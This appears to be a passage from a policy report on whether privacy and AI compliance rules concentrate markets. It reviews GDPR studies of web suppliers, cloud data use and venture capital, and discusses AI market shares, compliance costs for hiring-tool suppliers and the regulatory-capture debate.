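The Commission said that SMEs and small mid-caps bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs and would particularly benefit from the amendment, but its total does not show how much they would save. Trebbi and colleagues found that the burden in the United States was heaviest for firms of around 500 employees, which gives some support for extending SME concessions to firms with fewer than 750. The extension would also remove an advantage that SMEs had over these larger competitors.

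## What the GDPR did to market concentration

In the week after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, popular websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers than before, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of the year. In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) reviewed economists' studies of the law's effects on profits, data use, apps and investment, and found that they mostly, though not always, show harm to firms. Johnson also warns that good comparison groups are hard to find and that firms varied in how far they complied.

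### Websites and their suppliers in 2018

A news website might use one outside firm to sell advertising, another to count visitors and a third to host videos. When someone opens the site, their browser contacts each firm, so researchers can record which suppliers the site uses. In most markets, outsiders cannot observe buyers' choices on this scale.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned the homepages 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site had 14.5 suppliers just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week later. About three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. The number of advertising suppliers fell the most, from 4.4 to 3.3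 per site, and only privacy compliance suppliers gained.

Concentration, as measured by the HHI, rose because websites mainly dropped smaller suppliers. If every supplier had lost 15% of its customers, the average site would have used fewer suppliers, but market shares and the HHI would have stayed the same.

| Type of supplier | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
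|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17% rise in concentration is only 25 points because the starting level was low. In the first row, all web technology is one market and each Google service is a separate supplier. Concentration in audience measurement rose by a smaller percentage but by 239 points. For comparison, American regulators look closely at mergers that add 100 points. Two small categories, customer service tools and adverts designed to look like articles, became less concentrated in the first week.

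Google gained the most. Of the sites that had used both its advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Of the sites that did the same with Facebook and another social media supplier, 87.2% kept Facebook. Google's share of all links between sites and suppliers rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Both companies still lost customers. For example, the share of sites using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%.

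Without Google and Facebook, the HHI would have fallen from 46 to 43. If compliance costs had burdened smaller suppliers more in general, the rest of the market would probably have become more concentrated too. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so their results do not show whether websites paid more.

### Websites' choices and visitors' consent

Some economists had predicted that consent rules would help large firms, because people would more readily share data with a company they already knew. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. They compared the 14% of sites that had a known tool for cookie notices or consent with the rest. The concentration index rose by 25 points in both groups, or 19.8% for sites with a tool and 16.5% for the others.

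The study's scanner never clicked on anything, so it recorded the suppliers that a site contacted before the visitor had agreed or refused. The study cites a survey of 1,000 popular sites in the EU, none of which listed its suppliers in the first consent window. Most visitors therefore had little chance to accept Google and reject a start-up.

The comparison was not an experiment, and sites that installed a consent tool already used more suppliers than other sites did. Some owners may also have dropped obscure suppliers because they expected visitors to object to them, but the owners still made the decision. The study is relevant to the recruitment agency because website owners were also legally responsible for products they had not built and had to decide which suppliers to keep.

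### Why the rebound is hard to interpret

By December 2018, the average site again had about 14.6 suppliers and the overall HHI was back at 146. Johnson and colleagues warn against concluding that the law's effect lasted about six months, because they had no unaffected websites for comparison, not even American ones.

The number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year. At that rate, the average would have reached about 15 by December without the law, so the law might still have been holding it down. Three months after the deadline, American visitors encountered an average of 1.37 more suppliers per site than European visitors to the same sites.

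Most of the rebound came from sites connecting to suppliers already in the market that they had not used before, perhaps because those suppliers had improved their services. Only a third of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by the end of the year. Growth at the earlier rate would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Consent tools, which might have let sites bring back suppliers they had dropped, explain only about 1.4%.

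Weak enforcement may also have contributed. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have gradually concluded that they could safely use more suppliers.

Later events support this explanation. In 2020, the online advertising industry replaced its standard for recording consent, and sites that adopted the new version had to review their suppliers. Between August and October, the number of suppliers per site fell 7% and the HHI rose 24 points from 162. The French regulator then set a deadline of 1 April 2021 to comply with its cookie rules. Over the four weeks around that date, supplier use fell almost 4% and the HHI rose 11 points from 179.

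Concentration rose on three occasions when websites had a reason to review their suppliers. Another event at the same time could explain any one of these increases, but coincidence is less likely to explain all three. From January 2020 to June 2021, the index rose by about 39 points, more than it had in the week after the GDPR took effect.

### Google's gain in a second sample

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, studied the same industry with different data. They also found that the market became more concentrated and Google gained share, but their estimates are much smaller. Among websites with a European audience, Google's share rose by 0.5 percentage points, or 2.2% of its earlier share. Among other sites, it rose by 0.1 points.

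| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 27,303 of the most visited | 110,706, including many less popular ones |
| Where the browser appeared to be | France | California |
| Observations before the law | One, in the last two days | Roughly every two weeks for a year |
| How they counted Google | Each service separately | All services as one firm |
| Rise in the HHI | 25 points from 146, after one week | 26 points from 911, over six months |

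The similar rises of 25 and 26 points are a coincidence, because the two indices count Google differently. If Google were counted as a single firm, its share would add about 829 points (28.8²) to the index at 28.8% and about 1,018 at 31.9%. Its gain in the first sample would therefore have raised the index by almost 190 points, about seven times the rise in the second sample.

Timing probably explains part of this difference. The larger estimate comes from the week when the effect peaked, while the smaller one averages over six months in which the effect faded. Location probably matters too, because a browser in California may miss changes that a site made only for Europeans. Johnson and colleagues found that, three months after the deadline, sites with mostly European visitors used fewer suppliers for those visitors than before the law but had made no significant change for Americans.

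The second study uses a year of earlier data to adjust for existing trends. Its lower figure is less likely to include changes that were already under way, but it probably misses some of the law's effect.

On sites with a European audience, Google's share rose by 7.2% in visitor analytics and by 5.4% in advertising, where it was already strong. Its share fell by 7.5% in video and audio players and by 8% in tools for managing the code that suppliers add to a page. Excluding Google, the market became less concentrated, as it did in the first sample when Google and Facebook were excluded.

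Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) report in the published version of *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that less popular websites changed the most, which suggests that the law affected smaller organisations more. Johnson and colleagues found the deepest cuts at popular sites with many adverts. The results may be compatible, because popular sites had more suppliers to begin with. For example, a site that went from 40 suppliers to 34 would cut more suppliers than one that went from five to four, but a smaller proportion (15% rather than 20%).

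### Profits, data use and firm size

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that exposure to the GDPR reduced firms' profits by 8% and their sales by 2%. The fall in profits is much smaller as a share of sales. For example, a firm with sales of €1 million and a profit of €100,000 would lose €8,000, or 0.8% of its sales.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud company, which rents out storage and computing power, to compare about 33,000 customers that operated only in Europe or only in the United States. In the paper's February 2026 revision, European firms stored 13% less data than comparable American firms in the first year after the GDPR took effect. In the second year, they stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power. These gaps are relative to American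 firms, so European firms' storage may still have grown, but more slowly.

Demirer and colleagues then estimated how much the cost of data must have risen for firms to behave this way. Firms need computing power to use their data, so they can't easily replace one with the other. The researchers estimate that a 10% rise in the cost of data relative to computing reduces the ratio of data to computing by only about 3% to 4%, so even a modest fall in that ratio implies a large rise in the cost of data. They put the average rise at 22%.

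The effect on total costs was much smaller, because data is a small part of what firms spend. Data accounts for 23% of the combined cost of data and computing, which rose by 3.9%. Total production costs rose by 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for other service firms and 0.08% for manufacturers. A service firm outside software with production costs of €10 million a year would pay about €16,000 more.

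The GDPR raised the cost of data by an estimated 22% on average, and by less for larger firms, so a rise of about 25% is plausible for small firms. That figure does not apply to their total costs or profits. Software firms' total production costs rose by less than 1%, even though their data costs rose by 28%. People sometimes call the GDPR a 25% tax on small firms, but the extra cost is an estimate of how much harder the law made it to use data, not money paid to a government.

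The estimates of 0.1% to 0.6% cover only variable costs. Demirer and colleagues leave out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer, whom a firm may need however much data it holds. Only fixed costs favour large suppliers in the economic models, so a small rise in variable costs does not show that the law had little effect on competition. The study also leaves out multinational firms, which include most of the largest competitors.

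### Doubts about the cloud figures

Martin and von Grafenstein do not accept that the GDPR caused the gap in cloud use. They believe the law has harmed innovation overall, so they have no obvious reason to dismiss evidence of harm. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which includes computing as well as storage, so they see no reason why it would make storage more expensive relative to computing, as the cost estimate assumes. They also think that legal uncertainty, and rules that firms perceive as outright bans, hold back the use of data more than small cost increases do.

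Their second objection is that manufacturers had the largest falls, at 40% for storage and 32% for computing. But software and service firms handle more personal data, so the law should have affected them more. Finally, private investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe. American firms may have used more cloud services because of AI, in which case the gap would have little to do with privacy law.

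The 2026 revision offers possible answers to the point about manufacturers, though it does not present them as a reply. Manufacturers have employees and often sell to individuals, so the law covers some of their data. They may have had less advanced data systems and found it easier to collect less data than to manage it properly. They may also have needed the data less than software firms did.

Demirer and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. European and American firms had followed similar trends before the law. The results were similar for firms that used only this cloud provider and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers. Prices did not diverge between the two regions.

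None of these checks deals directly with the AI boom. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, so the boom would probably have increased computing at least as much as storage. The gap was larger for storage, which counts somewhat against AI as the whole explanation. A stronger test is whether the gap was larger in countries with stricter regulators. In the second year, the storage gap was about six percentage points larger in those countries, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

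### Apps and venture capital

Existing firms' costs reveal little about competitors that never started. The best-known study of this problem, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store disappeared around 2018 and that the number of new apps fell by half. It attributed both changes to the GDPR.

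Martin and von Grafenstein are unconvinced that the GDPR removed a third of the apps from Google's Play Store, and cite a 2022 critique by Kollnig and Binns. Google was removing low-quality apps at the time and had changed how it reviewed new ones, for reasons unrelated to privacy. Apple's App Store had no comparable wave of exits, although the GDPR applied there too. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed so many apps.

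The purge could explain many of the exits, and the new review process could explain some of the fall in new apps. The GDPR may still have deterred some developers, but the app figures cannot show how many.

The evidence on investment is stronger. Jia, Jin, Wagman and co-authors compared EU venture capital deals, in which investors buy part of a young company, with deals elsewhere. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise this research, which includes a 2025 paper on investment across the Atlantic. After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals fell by about 22% to 25% relative to the United States and earlier trends, and the average deal was up to 34% smaller. The falls were larger for younger companies and those that relied more on data.

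Most of the change came from American investors withdrawing, so European start-ups may have lost contacts and advice as well as money. Total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the estimates describe slower growth. They depend on the American market being a fair comparison. They also don't measure market shares directly. A start-up that failed to raise money in 2019 might, with funding, have become a serious competitor by 2025, or it might still have closed in 2020.

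### Studies that found little or no change

Several studies found that the GDPR changed less than people expected. Martin and von Grafenstein report that Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2025) found that the number of trackers on European websites kept growing after May 2018, with at most a slight slowdown. Kollnig and colleagues (2021) found that the law made little difference to the number of trackers in mobile apps. Zhuo and colleagues found no effect on how networks connected to each other, although web suppliers account for only a modest part of internet traffic.

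Research on European news sites found that the average number of third-party cookies fell from about 87 to 32 and then rose to 58, with no sign that more sites closed. By contrast, the number of suppliers in Johnson's sample recovered almost completely. One supplier can set several cookies, so the two measures can change by different amounts.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer analysed German survey data and found that, up to 2020, the GDPR had no negative effect on firms' total innovation but changed the kind of innovation they did. The share of sales from products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8%, and the share from entirely new products fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for much of the change. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the less original products were existing ones that firms had altered to comply with the law.

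These results are consistent with the rise in concentration. The total number of trackers can stay the same while Google supplies more of them, and total innovation may not fall even if small firms do less of the original work. But the results make it harder to claim that the GDPR transformed the European digital economy.

### Three mechanisms behind the figures

The GDPR could favour large firms in at least three ways, and the headline figures combine their effects. Compliance costs are harder on small firms when much of the cost is fixed. Restrictions on data hurt firms that depend on information from others, whereas large firms can collect it from their own customers. Buyers worried about legal risk choose suppliers they think are legally safe. The table lists the mechanisms that could have produced each result.

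| Result | Compliance cost | Restricted data | Buyers' caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites dropped small suppliers | Possible, but few suppliers left the market | Likely | Likely |
| European firms stored less data | Likely, if the GDPR caused the gap | Likely, if the GDPR caused the gap | Possible |
| Investors made fewer deals | Likely | Likely | Possible, if investors expected customers to avoid start-ups |
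| Small firms launched fewer original products | Likely | Likely | Possible |

Compliance costs probably explain little of what happened to websites' suppliers in the GDPR's first week, because fixed costs usually take longer than that to force suppliers out. Most suppliers stayed in business but lost customers. The largest supplier to disappear completely from sites with mostly European visitors had been on only 101 of them, according to Johnson and colleagues.

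Restrictions on data had a larger role. Among suppliers likely to use personal data, concentration rose by 19.3%, compared with 5.6% among the others. Martin and von Grafenstein cite two studies that show why established firms have an advantage when the law limits data. In one, a telecoms company asked its customers again for consent. Although 72% agreed to some form of data collection, only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with third parties, so a start-up hoping to buy such data would find very little for sale. In the other, voice-AI firms with large data stores of their own had bigger gains in customer satisfaction and financial performance after California's privacy law than firms without them.

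The websites that risked the largest fines relative to their European earnings cut the most suppliers, which suggests they acted partly out of caution. The GDPR's maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked as much as a similar site with many. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with a large share. Sites with no European visitors, which the law did not cover, cut fewer than those with a small share. Limits on European data alone would not easily explain why sites with a small share of European visitors cut more than sites with a large share.

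Websites may also have kept large suppliers out of caution. A website can share legal responsibility for what its supplier does with personal data, even if it cannot control the supplier. Peukert and colleagues suggest that owners may therefore prefer a large supplier, which has more resources to deal with legal challenges. Another possible explanation is that Google's products were better. Johnson and colleagues mention both explanations but cannot separate them. Website owners kept Google and Facebook in 2018 even though neither had joined the industry's standard for passing on visitors' consent, which meant extra compliance work for the owners. This suggests that convenience was not the reason.

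Legal caution can hurt a large, well-known supplier once a court has connected its name with a specific legal risk. Facebook's share of the market for "like", "share" and login buttons on sites with a European audience fell by 9.8%. Peukert and colleagues link this to Facebook's poor reputation for privacy and to court cases about websites' responsibility for its features. In June 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that an organisation running a page on Facebook shared responsibility for the data Facebook collected there.

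### Which mechanisms apply to AI oversight

AI oversight duties share two of these mechanisms, compliance cost and buyers' caution. These duties cost both the recruitment agency and its supplier money. The agency, like a website owner, is also responsible for how it uses a product it cannot fully inspect.

Restrictions on data are mostly a separate matter, because the duty to oversee a screening tool does not stop the supplier from collecting CVs. The AI Act's requirement for representative input data may even call for more data, since it is hard to check a tool for bias against older applicants if it has processed few of their CVs. The GDPR still limits what agencies and suppliers may do with CVs, as it did before the AI Act.

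The 17% rise in concentration is therefore a poor forecast of how oversight duties would affect it, because part of the rise came from limits on personal data that these duties do not impose. The 5.6% rise among suppliers unlikely to use such data may be a closer but still rough guide, because even those suppliers receive visitors' internet addresses, which count as personal data, and website owners had less reason to be cautious about those suppliers.

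A website with 14 suppliers can drop three overnight and keep working, but the agency probably has only one screening tool, so it can act on its caution only by replacing the tool or giving it up. Any shift towards large suppliers would then happen gradually, as contracts came up for renewal, and would be much harder to detect than a sudden fall in the last week of May 2018.

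## Whether compliance costs concentrate the AI market

Three companies already receive most business spending on AI models, a year before the EU's duties on high-risk systems begin. Compliance costs probably explain little of this, because training a leading model costs far more than complying with the rules for it. Compliance costs could matter more among firms that build applications, such as CV-screening tools, because these firms can rent a model cheaply.

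### Market shares in late 2026

By September 2026, businesses worldwide were spending on generative AI at a rate of $176.8 billion a year, up from $33 billion a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of this, up from 50% the year before. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic. Its research included a survey of almost 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026).

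In the narrower market for API access to models, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These shares imply an HHI of between 2,770 and 2,914 in 2025, depending on how the other developers divided the rest, and almost 4,100 in 2026, a rise of more than 1,100 points.

Some rules already applied, including the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. But Google lost more than half its share, even though it can afford compliance as easily as its rivals. Compliance costs that favour large firms would not cause that loss. Menlo Ventures thinks buyers are choosing models for their capability.

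Another investor's survey puts OpenAI first instead. The Decoder reports that Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, questioned 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. The executives expected its share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, which implies an HHI of about 3,500. In both surveys, three developers receive roughly nine tenths of the money.

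Many customers buy from more than one developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an American company that manages business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of the businesses that paid for AI paid both companies. The share paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month.

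Entering the market for AI agents is easier than growing in it. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the market, even though many firms develop agents. According to PPC Land, the authority identified these obstacles to growth: established companies have better data, running an agent for many users is expensive, and large platforms install their own agents by default. A start-up can rent a model and build an agent on it, but it cannot put that agent on every Android phone, as Google can with Gemini.

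Application firms' shares vary by type of software. Businesses spent $77.3 billion on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding tools, of which $24 billion went to the model developers' own coding agents. In human resources software, the category closest to the recruitment agency's tool, established software companies had 68% of spending, and start-ups that began with AI were already losing share to them before the EU's duties on hiring tools began. The 68% is the combined share of all the established companies, so it can't be used to calculate an HHI.

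### Concentration without regulation

Training a model takes specialised chips and data centres, and few companies supply either. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for these chips and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The five largest American technology firms were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. Large developers may also learn from their users' data, and several own the cloud services or office software through which they sell their models.

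The same brief describes strong competition among model developers. The number of firms developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over that period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers whose models performed best at their price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually held that position for only a few months.

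There seems to be no good public estimate of what current rules cost a leading developer. An older memo, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, assumed that compliance would take five people three months, which would cost $375,000 if each person costs $300,000 a year. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost over $100 million. Compliance would add less than 0.4% to that. The memo was preliminary and concerned a draft of the AI Act, but even a compliance cost 20 times higher would be a small part of the total.

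Compliance costs can be large relative to training costs when a developer trains cheaply. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a successful model for $294,000. That figure excludes the cost of the earlier model on which DeepSeek built it, but a compliance bill of $375,000 would more than double the cost of this later stage of training.

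The balance shifts further for an application firm that rents its model. Suppose the recruitment agency's tool uses 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each CV. The 600 applicants for the warehouse jobs would need 1.2 million tokens, which would cost 84 cents at $0.70 per million, the average price 岳 gives for closed models. A tool that reasoned at length about every CV might use 100 times as many tokens, and would still cost only $84.

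TechRound's *Experts Comment* puts the cost of a conformity assessment, including legal, technical and monitoring work, at six figures. This broadly matches the estimates for a supplier that has to set up a quality management system from scratch. Apart from salaries, compliance could be the largest fixed cost for a small supplier of hiring tools.

### Effects on each layer

Some rules apply only to the developers of the largest models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples, and notes that American bills often set a high threshold for the computing power used in training. Such rules impose costs on the largest developers but not on those below the threshold, so their direct effect is to reduce concentration slightly.

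The effect reverses at the threshold itself. Suppose a law costs each developer above it $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a leader with $50 billion and 4% for a challenger with $500 million. The challenger might keep its next model small enough to avoid the law. But a developer able to train a model large enough to be covered would probably already be spending hundreds of millions, so the $20 million would rarely determine whether it kept the model small.

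Developers may pass their compliance costs on to application firms. If developers raised their prices by 10%, ranking the 600 CVs would cost the agency's supplier about 8 cents more. Any price rises caused by rules for large models are therefore unlikely to drive out small suppliers of hiring tools.

Duties on high-risk systems fall on the application firms themselves. These duties probably push the market hardest towards concentration, because much of the cost is the same however many customers a firm has. The exemption for tools already on the market on 2 December 2027 may also help established suppliers. For a few years, some of them could avoid a cost that every new competitor has to pay from its first sale. To keep the exemption, they would have to leave their tools largely unchanged, and better tools could overtake them.

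These duties could also concentrate the market for AI models. A supplier of hiring tools needs technical information from the developer of its model. A large developer could write documentation for recruitment uses once and give it to thousands of customers. Suppliers might then prefer that developer to a cheaper one that left them to test the model themselves.

TechRound also cites a survey from February 2026 in which 58% of software developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays because of regulation. Firms attributed average losses of between €94,000 and €322,000 a year to legal uncertainty. The survey came before July, when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Losses of this size matter to a small firm, but they would increase concentration only if larger competitors lost less in proportion to their sales.

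Duties on deployers make a trusted supplier more valuable, because a buyer that cannot test a tool may pay for reassurance instead. The size of this effect depends on whether small buyers vet their suppliers at all. The median business in Kharazian's data spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, which would be about $650 a month for the agency. A firm with that budget is unlikely to spend thousands of dollars examining an unknown supplier. It may buy from a company it has heard of, or it may buy the cheapest tool without checking it, in which case the duty does not help large suppliers.

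Estimates of deployers' own costs vary widely. The official estimate for California's risk-assessment rule is 120 hours in the first year, or $12,000 at $100 an hour. AEI, an American think tank, published an exercise that used language models to simulate compliance officers. The estimates from Claude and Grok were 400 to 580 hours, or $40,000 to $58,000 at the same rate. A simulation cannot establish the true cost, but if the higher figures are right, some small businesses covered by the rule may stop using the tools it applies to, and suppliers that depend on those businesses would lose sales.

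### Three models of AI and competition

Economists have modelled how AI affects competition, but the main models do not include compliance costs as such. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studies the firms that use AI. In their model, firms differ in productivity and each must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms adopt first because they can spread that cost over more sales.

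When AI becomes cheaper or better, firms that already use it become more efficient and gain customers, which raises concentration. But smaller firms also start to use it and win customers back, which lowers concentration. The first effect is stronger when few firms use AI, and the second is stronger when many do.

In a hypothetical market that illustrates the pattern, one large firm has 40% of sales and six small firms have 10% each, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 2,200. The large firm adopts AI and grows to 52%, the others shrink to 8% each, and the HHI rises to 3,088. Three of the small firms then adopt AI and grow to 13% each. The large firm falls to 43%, the other three small firms fall to 6% each, and the HHI drops to 2,464.

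Firooz and colleagues put the turning point at an adoption rate of about 15%. By their measure, about 18% of American firms already use AI, so they expect concentration to fall as adoption spreads. Their data give this some support. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew faster also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase in that growth was associated with a rise of about 30% in the HHI. Between 2019 and 2025, the association was close to zero. However, markups continued to rise faster in industries that hired more people with AI skills.

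Job advertisements are a poor measure of AI adoption by non-expert deployers. The recruitment agency bought a finished tool and hired nobody with AI skills, so it would count as a firm without AI.

In the model, firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, and a duty to set up an oversight procedure would add to that cost. Firooz and colleagues find that, past the turning point, a lower fixed cost reduces concentration. By the same logic, a higher one should increase it, because some small firms would give up AI. The model's fixed cost also rises with a firm's productivity, so an oversight duty that cost every firm the same would burden small firms more than the modelled cost does. This reasoning covers competition among recruitment agencies but doesn't show what would happen among the suppliers of their tools.

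Qian and colleagues model the supply side as one model developer and two application firms that pay to adapt its model with their own data, and ask which policies benefit consumers. Policies that increase price competition between the application firms help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. When prices are lower, the firms earn less from a better product, so they have less reason to improve it. Subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low.

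Policies that increase competition on quality always help consumers in this model, but they raise the developer's profits and reduce those of the application firms. Requiring suppliers to publish comparable test results might be such a policy. The agency could then choose a better tool, while its supplier would have to spend more on improving the AI model and would keep less of the gain. The economic model assumes a fixed number of firms, so it cannot show whether an application firm would close, but lower profits would make it harder for one to cover compliance costs.

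Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, comes closer to the subject by adding a legal minimum level of safety. One developer again supplies several competing firms, and both the developer and the firms can pay for safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

c = a + b/n^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the second part is the cost of accidents, such as bad advice to a customer, which shrinks as the amount of safety training data, n, grows. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the cost of accidents. Safety is partly a fixed cost even without a law, because the data cost the same however much the firm sells. The saving applies to every unit, so a firm with 2,000 customers gains 100 times as much from the same improvement as a firm with 20.

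Tsoy's model assumes identical firms, so it does not capture this advantage of size. In the model, competition generally makes application firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its investment. A legal minimum for either investment increases safety, but a strict one reduces profits and can slow adoption or make the developer leave the market. The main model has only one developer, so it cannot predict whether a strict rule would replace many small developers with a few large ones.

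### Evidence from firms

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* found a link between concentration in AI innovation and concentration in sales. It also found that generative AI may create opportunities for smaller firms, while favouring those that already have strong capabilities. Neither result separates the effect of compliance costs from that of technology. A firm with many patents may gain market share because its products are better, because it can enforce its patents, or because it has a large legal department, and only the last of these reasons has much to do with compliance.

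In a more direct test, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined medical devices that use AI. It used six years of data to compare device approvals, patent filings and venture funding before and after the EU announced the AI Act. Nearly all of the sources showed no sustained, statistically significant change. The exception was the OECD's data, in which average values differed between EU and non-EU countries.

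Medical devices may be a special case, because their makers already had to comply with strict product rules and many had quality management systems. The study also tested the effect of announcing a law whose duties for these devices begin only in August 2028. A firm might ignore a distant deadline and still struggle when it arrives. Counts of approvals and patents also do not measure market share, since ten approvals could go to ten firms or to one.

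The number of new AI start-ups in general fell in the EU relative to the United States after the announcement in April 2021. But the United States is a doubtful comparison, because American investors' enthusiasm for generative AI soon gave founders there a separate reason to start companies.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. If the market is concentrated because training is expensive, these models should weaken the leaders by giving competitors a trained model free. But open-weight models should do less well than their price and quality would suggest if buyers mainly want a supplier who will vouch for the product.

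Open models' share of American businesses' AI use, measured in tokens, rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, 岳 reports. Their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Price alone can explain the gap between use and spending, so it need not reflect distrust. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones. With 19% of tokens at the lower price and 81% at the higher one, open models would receive 4.2% of spending.

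A 19% share is still modest for something that costs less than a fifth as much. Quality is one likely reason, since the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in October in Kharazian's data. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

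The open-weight segment is also concentrated. The Chinese model family Kimi receives 61% of American businesses' spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. These shares give an HHI of about 4,100, almost the same as for API spending as a whole. The figure overstates the developers' power, though, because a customer who dislikes a new version of Kimi can keep running the old one, and several companies can sell access to the same model.

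Using an open model changes who provides assurance. Suppose the agency's supplier replaces a closed model with Kimi. The supplier is still the provider of the hiring tool and must show that the tool complies, so the agency can still ask it for instructions and test results. But the supplier may have no contract with Kimi's developer and nobody there to answer its questions. Article 53 of the AI Act also exempts developers of many open-source models from giving documentation to firms that build on them, unless the model is in the most powerful class. If the agency downloads Kimi and builds its own ranking tool, it takes on the provider's duties.

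Open models have an advantage for oversight because an outside expert can test one without the developer's permission. The model also stays the same until its user replaces it, so test results remain valid until then. Several small suppliers using the same model could share the cost of one test. However, this helps only those who can arrange a test. A non-expert deployer that wants someone to call when the tool goes wrong still needs a supplier, even if the model itself is free.

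At current prices, the agency's supplier would save 68 cents on the warehouse job by using an open model, far less than the cost of one extra hour of documentation. Suppliers of high-risk tools that use few tokens may therefore choose closed models even if open ones are good enough. For an agent that works for hours on each task, the saving could outweigh the cost of the extra documentation.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

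In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping the rules to suit itself.

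The economic case for that charge is the fixed-cost argument. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* adds that large firms can sincerely want consumer protection and also benefit from rules they are well equipped to follow. The institute, a free-market think tank, points out that OpenAI's leaders asked Congress for AI licensing in 2023.

The institute's evidence from other industries is mixed. The number of small American banks fell by 30% between 2012 and 2019, after Congress passed a major banking law in 2010. But the number of banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law can explain only part of the decline. The institute also relies on a rise in market concentration in the week after the GDPR took effect, but most of that rise had disappeared by the end of the year.

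Defenders of rules for leading developers reply that small start-ups would be exempt. This answers the objection for small application firms, but it is less convincing for a developer about to reach the threshold, or for one that publishes open models and earns little from them. A legislature could also lower the threshold later, or leave it unchanged while ordinary training runs grew past it.

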